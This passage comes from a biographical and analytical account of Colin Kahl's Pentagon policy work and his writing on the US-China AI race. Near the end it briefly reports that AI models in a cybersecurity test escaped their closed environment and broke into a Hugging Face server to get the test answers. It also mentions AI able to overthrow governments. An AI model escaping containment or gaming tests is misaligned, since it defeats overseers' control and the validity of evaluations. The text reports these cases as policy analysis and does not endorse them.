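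Many reviewers found the strategy unclear. Brookings' *There is a lot to like in the 2022 National Defense Strategy* warned that readers wanting clear priorities and a detailed explanation of how its means would achieve its ends would find it "unfulfilling". A contributor to the Stimson Center's *Experts React* liked the distinction between pacing, acute and persistent threats but saw no convincing plan for reorienting the department. Mike Gallagher, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that integrated deterrence had already failed in Ukraine and gave the administration an excuse to shrink conventional forces.

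The charge of vagueness is largely fair, since almost any useful policy could count as integrated deterrence. But the document does limit the Pentagon's role, saying it should use its forces day to day for a narrower set of tasks and often leave coercion short of war to diplomats, intelligence agencies and economic officials.

On spending, Austin answered that the combat credibility of American forces "remains central to integrated deterrence", according to the 104th Fighter Wing's *DOD Releases National Defense Strategy, Missile Defense, Nuclear Posture Reviews*. Kahl pointed to a one-year request of $28 billion for space and $11 billion for cyber. But members of both parties in Congress voted to authorize about $45 billion more for defense than Biden had asked for. Ukraine is a less clear failure than Gallagher suggested, because the strategy aimed to deter Russian attacks on the United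 States and its allies, and Ukraine was not an ally. Still, Russia invaded after Biden had ruled out sending troops and threatened severe sanctions, which suggests that economic threats alone do little to deter an invasion.

The strategy also raised a newer problem: the United States would have to deter two nuclear peers at once. China had about 400 nuclear weapons in 2022, by Kahl's figure, and seemed intent on matching the United States by the early 2030s. Kahl argued that America needed enough weapons to survive a first strike and still threaten unacceptable retaliation, with some held in reserve for the other rival. He rejected the idea that it needed 3,001 if Russia had 2,000 and China 1,000. He was confident that America had enough weapons and would continue to, but he called the three-sided problem "a work in progress".

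### AUKUS and Pacific bases

CISAC credits Kahl with leading the negotiation of AUKUS, the September 2021 pact under which the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Karlin and White House officials also played large parts in the negotiation. Under the detailed plan of March 2023, the United States would sell Australia at least three submarines from the early 2030s. American shipyards were then finishing fewer submarines a year than the US Navy wanted, and this shortfall remains the main practical objection to the pact. The Trump administration reviewed the pact in 2025 and kept it.

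In early 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases, for a total of nine, and Japan agreed to host a Marine regiment on Okinawa equipped to fight from small islands. Australia accepted more visits by American aircraft and submarines. Applying the ideas of denial and resilience, Kahl wanted to spread forces out so that China could not cripple them by hitting a few large bases. The arrangements do not settle whether each host would let Americans fight from its soil in a war over Taiwan.

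### Arming Ukraine

Kahl led the Pentagon's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States supplied weapons in two ways. The president could order them from American stocks, and some arrived within days of the order. The Pentagon could also buy them from manufacturers, which took at least a couple of months and sometimes more than a year. Kahl said the first method had pushed the bureaucracy past its comfort level because it drew heavily on the department's own stocks and tested its usual limits on releasing sensitive technology.

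Officials had to consider whether a weapon would help in the current fighting, whether Ukraine could operate and repair it, whether American forces could spare it, and how Russia might react. Their fear of escalation was clearest in decisions about range. In mid-2022 the United States sent HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher, with rockets that could fly about 50 miles, after Ukraine promised not to fire them into Russia. It withheld ATACMS, a missile for the same launcher with a range of up to about 190 miles. Kahl argued that Russia had no veto over American aid but that Ukraine did not need ATACMS for the battle it was fighting.

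By July 2023, Ukraine's counteroffensive was moving slowly through minefields and trenches, and its gunners were using shells faster than Western factories could replace them. On July 7, Kahl announced an $800 million package that included cluster munitions, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. These artillery shells scatter small bomblets. One type, the M864, holds 72 bomblets and can cover more than four football fields, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden relents on cluster munitions for Ukraine. Will ATACMS be next?*.

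Kahl's first reason for sending cluster munitions to Ukraine was "the urgency of the moment," according to European Pravda's *Pentagon explains provision of cluster munitions to Ukraine despite threat to civilians* (2023). NV's *Cluster munitions for Ukraine a temporary measure* (2023) reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the transfer a stopgap until factories made enough ordinary shells. Kahl said the United States would send only shells whose bomblets had a dud rate of 2.35 percent or less, compared with 30 to 40 percent for Russia's. Ukraine had promised in writing not to use them in populated urban areas and to record where it used them so it could clear unexploded bomblets later. Kahl argued that a Russian victory would be the worst outcome for Ukrainian civilians.

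CIVIC's *U.S. Cluster Munition Coalition Condemns U.S. Decision to Transfer Cluster Munitions* (2023) objected that duds kill people, especially children, for decades. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Campaign Shocked by US Decision to Transfer Banned Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2023) noted that a 2008 convention prohibits the weapons, though the United States, Ukraine and Russia never joined it. Biden also had to override a limit in American law that barred exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 percent.

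The harm these shells cause depends heavily on their dud rate. At 2.35 percent, an M864 shell leaves fewer than two live bomblets on the ground. Older military estimates for this family of shells ran to 14 percent or more, which would leave about ten. Kahl's comparison with Russia has the same weakness as his earlier comparison of Iraq with Vietnam and Chechnya, because doing better than a much worse army does not show that the harm is acceptable. His better argument was that Ukraine had asked for the shells, would fire them on its own land and might otherwise run short of ammunition. The shells helped keep Ukraine's guns firing, but the counteroffensive stalled by autumn. Washington sent several more batches over the following year, although the shells had been described as a stopgap.

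Many of Ukraine's supporters thought the approach too slow. Washington refused or delayed sending Patriot air defenses, tanks, F-16 fighters and ATACMS before approving each of them. Kahl told Congress in February 2023 that even older F-16s would take about 18 months to deliver, and that Ukraine had more pressing needs. The first ones arrived in the summer of 2024, about when he had predicted. But a long delivery time is also a reason to decide early, and Biden did not back training Ukrainian pilots until May 2023.

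Other critics thought Washington was risking war with Russia or weakening its readiness for one with China. Elbridge Colby, who would later hold Kahl's job, argued that Ukraine was drawing weapons and attention away from Taiwan. Kahl replied that Austin checked each transfer against American readiness and that stocks had not fallen to a dangerous level, though he conceded that the war had exposed weaknesses in the defense industry. He also thought that letting a large country conquer a smaller neighbor would invite more such wars.

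By the end of Biden's term, Ukraine was firing ATACMS into Russia, and Russia had neither attacked a NATO member nor used a nuclear weapon. That is fairly good evidence that Washington could have sent some weapons sooner. The evidence is weaker for the fall of 2022, when Russian lines were collapsing and the nuclear danger was probably at its highest. Moscow may also have tolerated each step because the steps were small.

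Kahl's forecasts on the day of the November 2022 midterm elections had mixed results. He said Vladimir Putin planned to outwait the West, and he expected both parties to keep strongly supporting Ukraine whatever the election results. Republicans won the House, and a large aid request from Biden then waited there for about six months, until April 2024. Kahl also said Russia had already failed to destroy Ukraine as an independent state, which remains true. The Washington Examiner's *Putin fumes as Ukraine hits military targets deep inside Russia* cites a report that Russia had gained less than 1.5 percent of Ukraine's territory since the start of 2024.

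The Freeman Spogli Institute says Kahl helped secure more than $40 billion in military aid for Ukraine. That is nearly all Washington had committed by the time he left, so the figure is best read as the size of the program he helped run. Congress provided the money and Biden approved the packages.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear control

In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human action. Kahl's office issued the directive, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the revision kept the central rule that designers must make sure the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

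The rule does not specify how much judgment people must exercise, and nobody has to approve each target. The directive had never banned autonomous weapons or required a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the revision. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its controls, training and doctrine allow people to exercise that judgment. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time the commander intended and, under a new requirement, within the intended area. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions.

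| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Chooses and attacks targets by itself, outside the exceptions below | Before development and again before fielding |
| Approved autonomous weapon with substantially different algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings | Both reviews again |
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected, with no autonomous mode | None |
| Defends bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attack, under an operator's supervision, and targets equipment only | None |
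| Defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under an operator's supervision, and targets equipment only | None |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | None |

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an urgent military need.

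Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made an unclear process workable without adding major limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon would not say whether any weapon had ever gone through the review, and that the directive did nothing to slow the spread of such weapons. The first objection is especially hard to answer because outsiders cannot judge a safeguard without knowing whether it has been used.

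The directive gave Kahl a say in every senior review and put him in charge of a new working group that advises on those reviews. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office's emerging capabilities team, guided the revision and explained it to reporters, according to CSIS and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Kahl seems to have mainly supervised the work, and no public account credits him with a particular provision.

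The policy was apparently still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued for updating its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It may soon change, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were working to set it up.

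The Biden administration made a stricter promise about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Karlin led that review too, under Kahl, but it is not publicly known who wrote the sentence.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the Trump administration reaffirmed the American commitment in May 2026. Congress endorsed a narrower version in its defense law for 2025, which calls for human action in carrying out the president's decision but does not mention human involvement in informing it. The omission matters because an AI system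 that misread a radar signal could mislead a president, even if only people could launch the missiles. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what AI may do to inform the decision.

### Departure

In June 2023, Austin awarded Kahl the Distinguished Public Service Medal, the highest honor a defense secretary can give a civilian. Karlin received the same medal that year. Kahl left the Pentagon on July 17, shortly after a NATO summit in Vilnius, and returned to Stanford, which had given him a two-year leave. Biden nominated Derek Chollet, a State Department official, to replace him, but the Senate never confirmed Chollet. Acting officials filled the post until Colby took over in April 2025.

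## Stanford and the argument about an AI race with China

Kahl returned to Stanford in the fall of 2023. He had worked there for about three years before joining the Biden administration, arriving in 2018 by his own account or in 2017 according to the Freeman Spogli Institute. He was a senior fellow at the institute and co-director of CISAC, and he wrote *Aftershocks*, a book about the politics of the COVID-19 pandemic, with foreign policy scholar Thomas Wright. The book came out in 2021, after Kahl had gone back to the Pentagon.

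Kahl describes the book's subject as "the negative synergy between transnational threats and great power competition." Rivalry keeps governments from cooperating against a danger that none of them can handle alone, and the damage then gives them new reasons to blame one another. In March 2020, for example, the G7 foreign ministers issued no joint statement on the pandemic because Washington insisted on the phrase "Wuhan virus." Relations between Washington and Beijing worsened as the deaths mounted, but they had already been worsening before the pandemic, so COVID-19 is better evidence that rivalry hinders cooperation than that a shared threat deepens rivalry.

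He still holds a dark view of world politics. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) introduces an October podcast in which Kahl interviewed Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence. Kahl called the present the most turbulent period since the end of the Cold War, and arguably since the years between the world wars. He asked whether the order built after 1945 had been the exception and the world was now going back to normal. Zegart said that the old order would not return and argued that a country's weapons factories may now deter enemies better than its front-line forces.

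### The institute and the dispute over its director

After his return Kahl ran CISAC's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which studies cybersecurity, AI, and how the United States and its allies can keep their lead in both. In November 2025 Stanford named him director of FSI, effective January 1, 2026. He succeeded Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Russia who had led the institute since 2015.

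*Colin Kahl, “Russiagate” Promoter, Appointed as Director of Freeman Spogli Institute*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argued that his partisanship disqualified him. It cited the tweets that had nearly blocked his confirmation, his warnings of wars that did not happen, and a 2017 post saying that the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports on Trump and Russia, had held up "pretty well". It also presented as fact the unproven charge that he had disclosed classified information.

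Kahl wrote that at the Pentagon he never asked or cared which party his staff supported. He promised to run FSI in the same spirit and offer nonpartisan advice "regardless of who is in power."

The Review's account and Kahl's could both be accurate, because the Review was mostly judging what he had written about politicians while out of office, and he was describing how he manages people. Investigators never confirmed the dossier's central claims, so his 2017 post showed poor judgment that happened to suit his politics. But the Review gave no example of him treating a colleague or researcher differently because of party. His hiring and the research he backs at FSI would be better evidence, but he has been director for less than a year.

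Kahl discloses several outside roles in Brookings' *Colin Kahl*. He is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, a leadership fellow at the NobleReach Foundation and a fellow at Johns Hopkins University's Kissinger Center. He is a senior adviser to the research organization RAND and the consulting firm Macro Advisory Partners. He belongs to the Council on Foreign Relations and sits on the advisory board of the advocacy group Foreign Policy for America. He served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, until April 2025.

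### Three essays and five races

Kahl has written three essays on AI and China for *Foreign Affairs*, and his view of the contest changed from one to the next. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy*, from January 2025, described a single race that the United States was leading, and its subtitle urged Trump to build on Biden's work. Kahl thought AI might soon reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as matching the smartest humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

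By July 2025, Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND had split the contest into five races in *The Real AI Race* and argued that innovation alone would not win it. *The Myth of the AI Race* went further in January 2026, with a subtitle stating that neither country could achieve true dominance. In a year, Kahl had moved from asking how the United States could stay ahead to asking how it should manage a long competition with no winner.

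*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, summarizes the five races and what the two wanted the government to do about each. Chivvis and Kahl discussed the races at greater length in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment podcast.

| Race | Who leads, in Kahl's view | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation: building the most capable models and, eventually, AGI | The United States, by months in models and years in chips | Secure energy, talent and compute for the labs; enforce export controls; protect labs from spies |
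| National security adoption: using AI in military and intelligence work | Unsettled, but China moves commercial technology into its military more easily | Test new models early; develop cyber and biological defenses with AI companies |
| Economic adoption: using AI across industry while managing lost jobs | The United States in software, China in robots and manufacturing | Tax credits and grants for industrial AI; retraining and better unemployment benefits |
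| Global technology stack: supplying the chips, data centers, models and standards that other countries use | The United States in wealthy markets; China is moving into poorer ones | Government-backed finance for digital infrastructure in developing countries |
| Race to the bottom: cutting corners on safety to go faster | Both should avoid it | Crisis simulations; narrow cooperation with China |

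In November 2025 Kahl estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones, compared with one or two years not long before. He thought China was much further behind in chips, and when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that Huawei was close behind, Kahl called the idea "ridiculous." He said Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910, was 60 to 70 percent as good as Nvidia's H100, which he dated to 2022. Huawei would make several hundred thousand Ascend 910s that year, while Nvidia would ship seven million chips, many of them far better than the H100. On those figures, Nvidia's output that year had more than ten times the computing power of Huawei's. Export controls kept China from buying the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

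In the military race, Kahl expects AI to help most with analyzing huge amounts of data from satellites, drones and intercepted signals. He was also fairly relaxed about weapons that finish an attack by themselves. In Ukraine, when jamming cuts a drone's link to its pilot, software can guide the drone the rest of the way. Kahl compared this to an American missile that can circle until an enemy radar switches on and then home in on it. If commanders have good reason to trust the sensor, and the attack is lawful, he said, "it's just a weapon." The comparison understates the drone's difficulty, because its camera may have to tell a soldier from a farmer, while a military radar gives off a distinctive signal. He also said that his office's directive on autonomous weapons required meaningful human oversight "at all times", which is stricter than the directive's wording.

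China has its clearest lead in factories. It installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. Kahl thought Beijing would accept automation more readily because China's population is aging. In the United States, he expected entry-level office jobs to disappear first, and he wanted schools and employers to prepare people to work with AI before that happened.

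His case for the fourth race is partly about political values. Leading Chinese models avoid questions about Tiananmen Square or repeat the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. His students, writing memos on a crisis in the South China Sea, asked one American and one Chinese model how Beijing would respond and got very different answers. Kahl presents the spread of American AI as a way to defend democracy abroad, not to promote it. When Chivvis asked whether American AI would also strengthen authoritarian governments that bought it, Kahl conceded that it could. This is a problem for his argument because, by his own account, American investment goes first to rich or populous countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

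Kahl's argument is stronger when it comes to poorer countries. American companies build where they expect customers, while China offers what he calls "AI in a box": subsidized data centers and, if needed, the roads, power and telephone networks to support them. Speakers at a May 2026 panel described the same gap, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI Scholars Examine AI, Biotech Advances, and Geopolitical Competition*. Kahl wants Washington to use its export credit and development finance agencies where private investors won't go.

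### Asymmetric AI bipolarity

Kahl's 2026 forecast is that the United States and China will each lead in different parts of AI. He calls this an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. The argument in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. The competition has several parts, including the best models, compute, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and AI built into robots, vehicles and weapons.
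2. An edge in one part does not automatically bring an edge in the others.
3. American firms make the best models and have a much larger lead in compute.
4. For everyday work such as translation or routine code, the best Chinese models are already nearly as good.
5. Chinese companies can spread this cheaper technology abroad and apply AI to machines, factories and infrastructure.

As a result, American firms will probably lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms gain ground in the physical economy and in many foreign markets. The second premise is the most important, and it fits the facts so far, since China has installed far more robots than the United States with far less compute. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* explains that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress.

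Kahl thought Trump had made a divided outcome more likely in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The administration reasoned that "good enough" chips would earn money for American firms and keep China using American technology without endangering America's lead. Kahl objected that the chips would help China where it was already strong, in spreading cheaper AI and building it into machines. His own figures support him, since Huawei's best chip fell short of the H100, and the H200 is an H100 with more and faster high-bandwidth memory, which export controls were meant to keep from China. But if a single sales policy can change the likely outcome, his forecast depends on Washington's choices as well as on the structure of the competition.

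Kahl has measured the American share of AI compute in two ways. In November 2025 he said that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by large American cloud companies, and that China had about 15 percent. In January 2026 he wrote that American firms controlled roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms about 10 percent. The first American figure counts everything on American soil as well as what American companies run elsewhere. The second counts only what American firms control, so the lower figures do not show that either country lost ground in those two months.

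### The model gap, smuggled chips and distillation

By the summer of 2026 the gap in models had barely changed. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Kahl interviewed two former colleagues who now run national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put the leading Chinese models six to nine months behind, and OpenAI's Sasha Baker said about six months. Their employers compete with the Chinese labs, so they are not neutral judges. The Chinese company Moonshot AI claimed that its Kimi K3, released in July, was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said K3 was probably China's most capable model, but cited a joint American and British government assessment against the company's claim.

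Distillation is part of the explanation. As Kahl described it, a Chinese lab trains its own model, then asks Claude or GPT a great many questions and uses the answers to improve its model. Chhabra thought the American lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese labs had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

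Kahl also said that Chinese labs had trained on smuggled Nvidia chips and on computing power rented in countries such as Malaysia. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from December, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in China at $10 billion. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. The Commerce Department has issued a rule on remote access to American computing power. Kahl asked his guests whether this made export controls a "fool's errand" or an effort Washington had to keep up. Chhabra replied that China might already be ahead without the controls, and that a lab that steals another's methods still needs the computing power to use them.

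This evidence fits Kahl's second premise well, since an enormous advantage in compute has given American labs a lead of only about six months in models. It fits less well with his remark in November 2025 that the controls "actually" gave the United States time, because smuggling and distillation had used up some of that time.

His forecast about China's reach abroad also now looks less secure. Chinese labs have won users by letting anyone download their models, but Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful ones to stop being freely available. Kahl had himself asked that summer whether Beijing would keep allowing the release of models that could hack Chinese infrastructure or get around its censorship. If Beijing stops allowing it, China will lose one of its easiest ways of spreading its technology.

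### Is there a finish line?

Kahl's forecast would be wrong if the first country to build a powerful enough system could use it to overpower everyone else. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* suggests that AI far beyond human ability might neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons, for example through cyberattacks. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

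Neither source treats this as a reason to race. Chinese planners who expected permanent subordination might attack American data centers first, and Christiano wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can keep China from stealing it. But if such an advantage is possible, China's lead in robots might matter very little.

Kahl and Mitre argue that being first may not prove decisive as frontier models become more accessible. That depends on how much AI speeds up research. If it made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would advance that quickly, because returns usually diminish and because the need for chips, factories and electricity would slow it. Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, also rejects the idea of a decisive advantage and says the United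 States should build more power and revive manufacturing. The steady gap through 2026 supports Kahl's view so far, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen once AI did most of the research itself.

Arbel and Tokson agree with Kahl that there is no finish line, but they think talk of a race is harmful in itself. It gives companies an excuse to neglect safety and worsens the security dilemma between countries, a concept Kahl applied to civil wars in his thesis. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that AI companies promoted the story because it served them.

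Kahl shares some of that suspicion, as his impatience with Huang shows. But he thinks the race is "baked in" to the rivalry between the two governments and among the companies, so dropping the word would change little. He told Chivvis that the prospect of a slowdown under Trump was "zero". By the summer of 2026 he was describing how the administration had held back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Those steps delayed the use of the models more than their development, but Washington had more room to act than he had suggested. By then he was concerned that the companies needed clear standards and a predictable process for government testing.

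### Shared dangers and talks with Beijing

Kahl thinks a serious incident is the most likely thing to slow AI down. In November 2025, his greatest near-term fear was a cyberattack that used AI coding tools to shut down hospitals or a power grid. He also worried that AI would help terrorists make a pathogen deadlier than COVID-19. He thought the danger of AI pursuing its own goals was further off, perhaps within five years, because the systems were not yet effective enough at acting in the world.

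That estimate soon looked too relaxed. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had reported that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their closed environment and broken into a server at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test answers. Kahl now stressed that powerful AI agents could do harm without evil intent, by pursuing a task in ways their makers had not foreseen.

He sees a "narrow path" to cooperation on these dangers. Neither government wants terrorists to have such tools, and the Chinese Communist Party is "obsessed with control", so it has its own reasons to keep humans in charge of AI. The two sides need not agree on which values the models should follow. Kahl cites the Cold War campaign against smallpox and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. He and Mitre proposed that the two countries start by exchanging information about AI incidents and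 safety practices.

Kahl does not expect either side to agree to slow down, because inspectors would struggle to verify limits on software that runs in everything, whereas they can count bombers on a runway. He also thinks a war over Taiwan would itself be a catastrophe, and that AI could help prevent one. Cheap drones have made it hard for either army to take ground in Ukraine, and he believes they could deter a Chinese landing on Taiwan, though he admitted that one could argue the opposite.

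Kahl was pessimistic about talks with Beijing. He said the Biden administration had tried repeatedly, but Beijing treated each conversation as a favor and expected the United States, in return, to lift export controls or promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The one meaningful result was the 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. He had seen "zero appetite" for talks in the Trump administration, though he hoped a trade deal might make them possible.

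Diplomacy on AI risk moved faster than Kahl expected. By September 2026, catastrophic AI risk was at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A November Brookings event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, discussed a formal dialogue between the two governments and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, close to what Kahl and Mitre had suggested.

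In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) also thinks the two countries can cooperate without trust, but warns that rules limited to what they can agree on today may soon be obsolete. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) calls for a deal to control the pace of AI development and argues that Beijing will refuse one that leaves it permanently in second place. Kahl's plan avoids that obstacle because it doesn't require either country to slow down, but for the same reason it would do little about dangers caused by rapid development.
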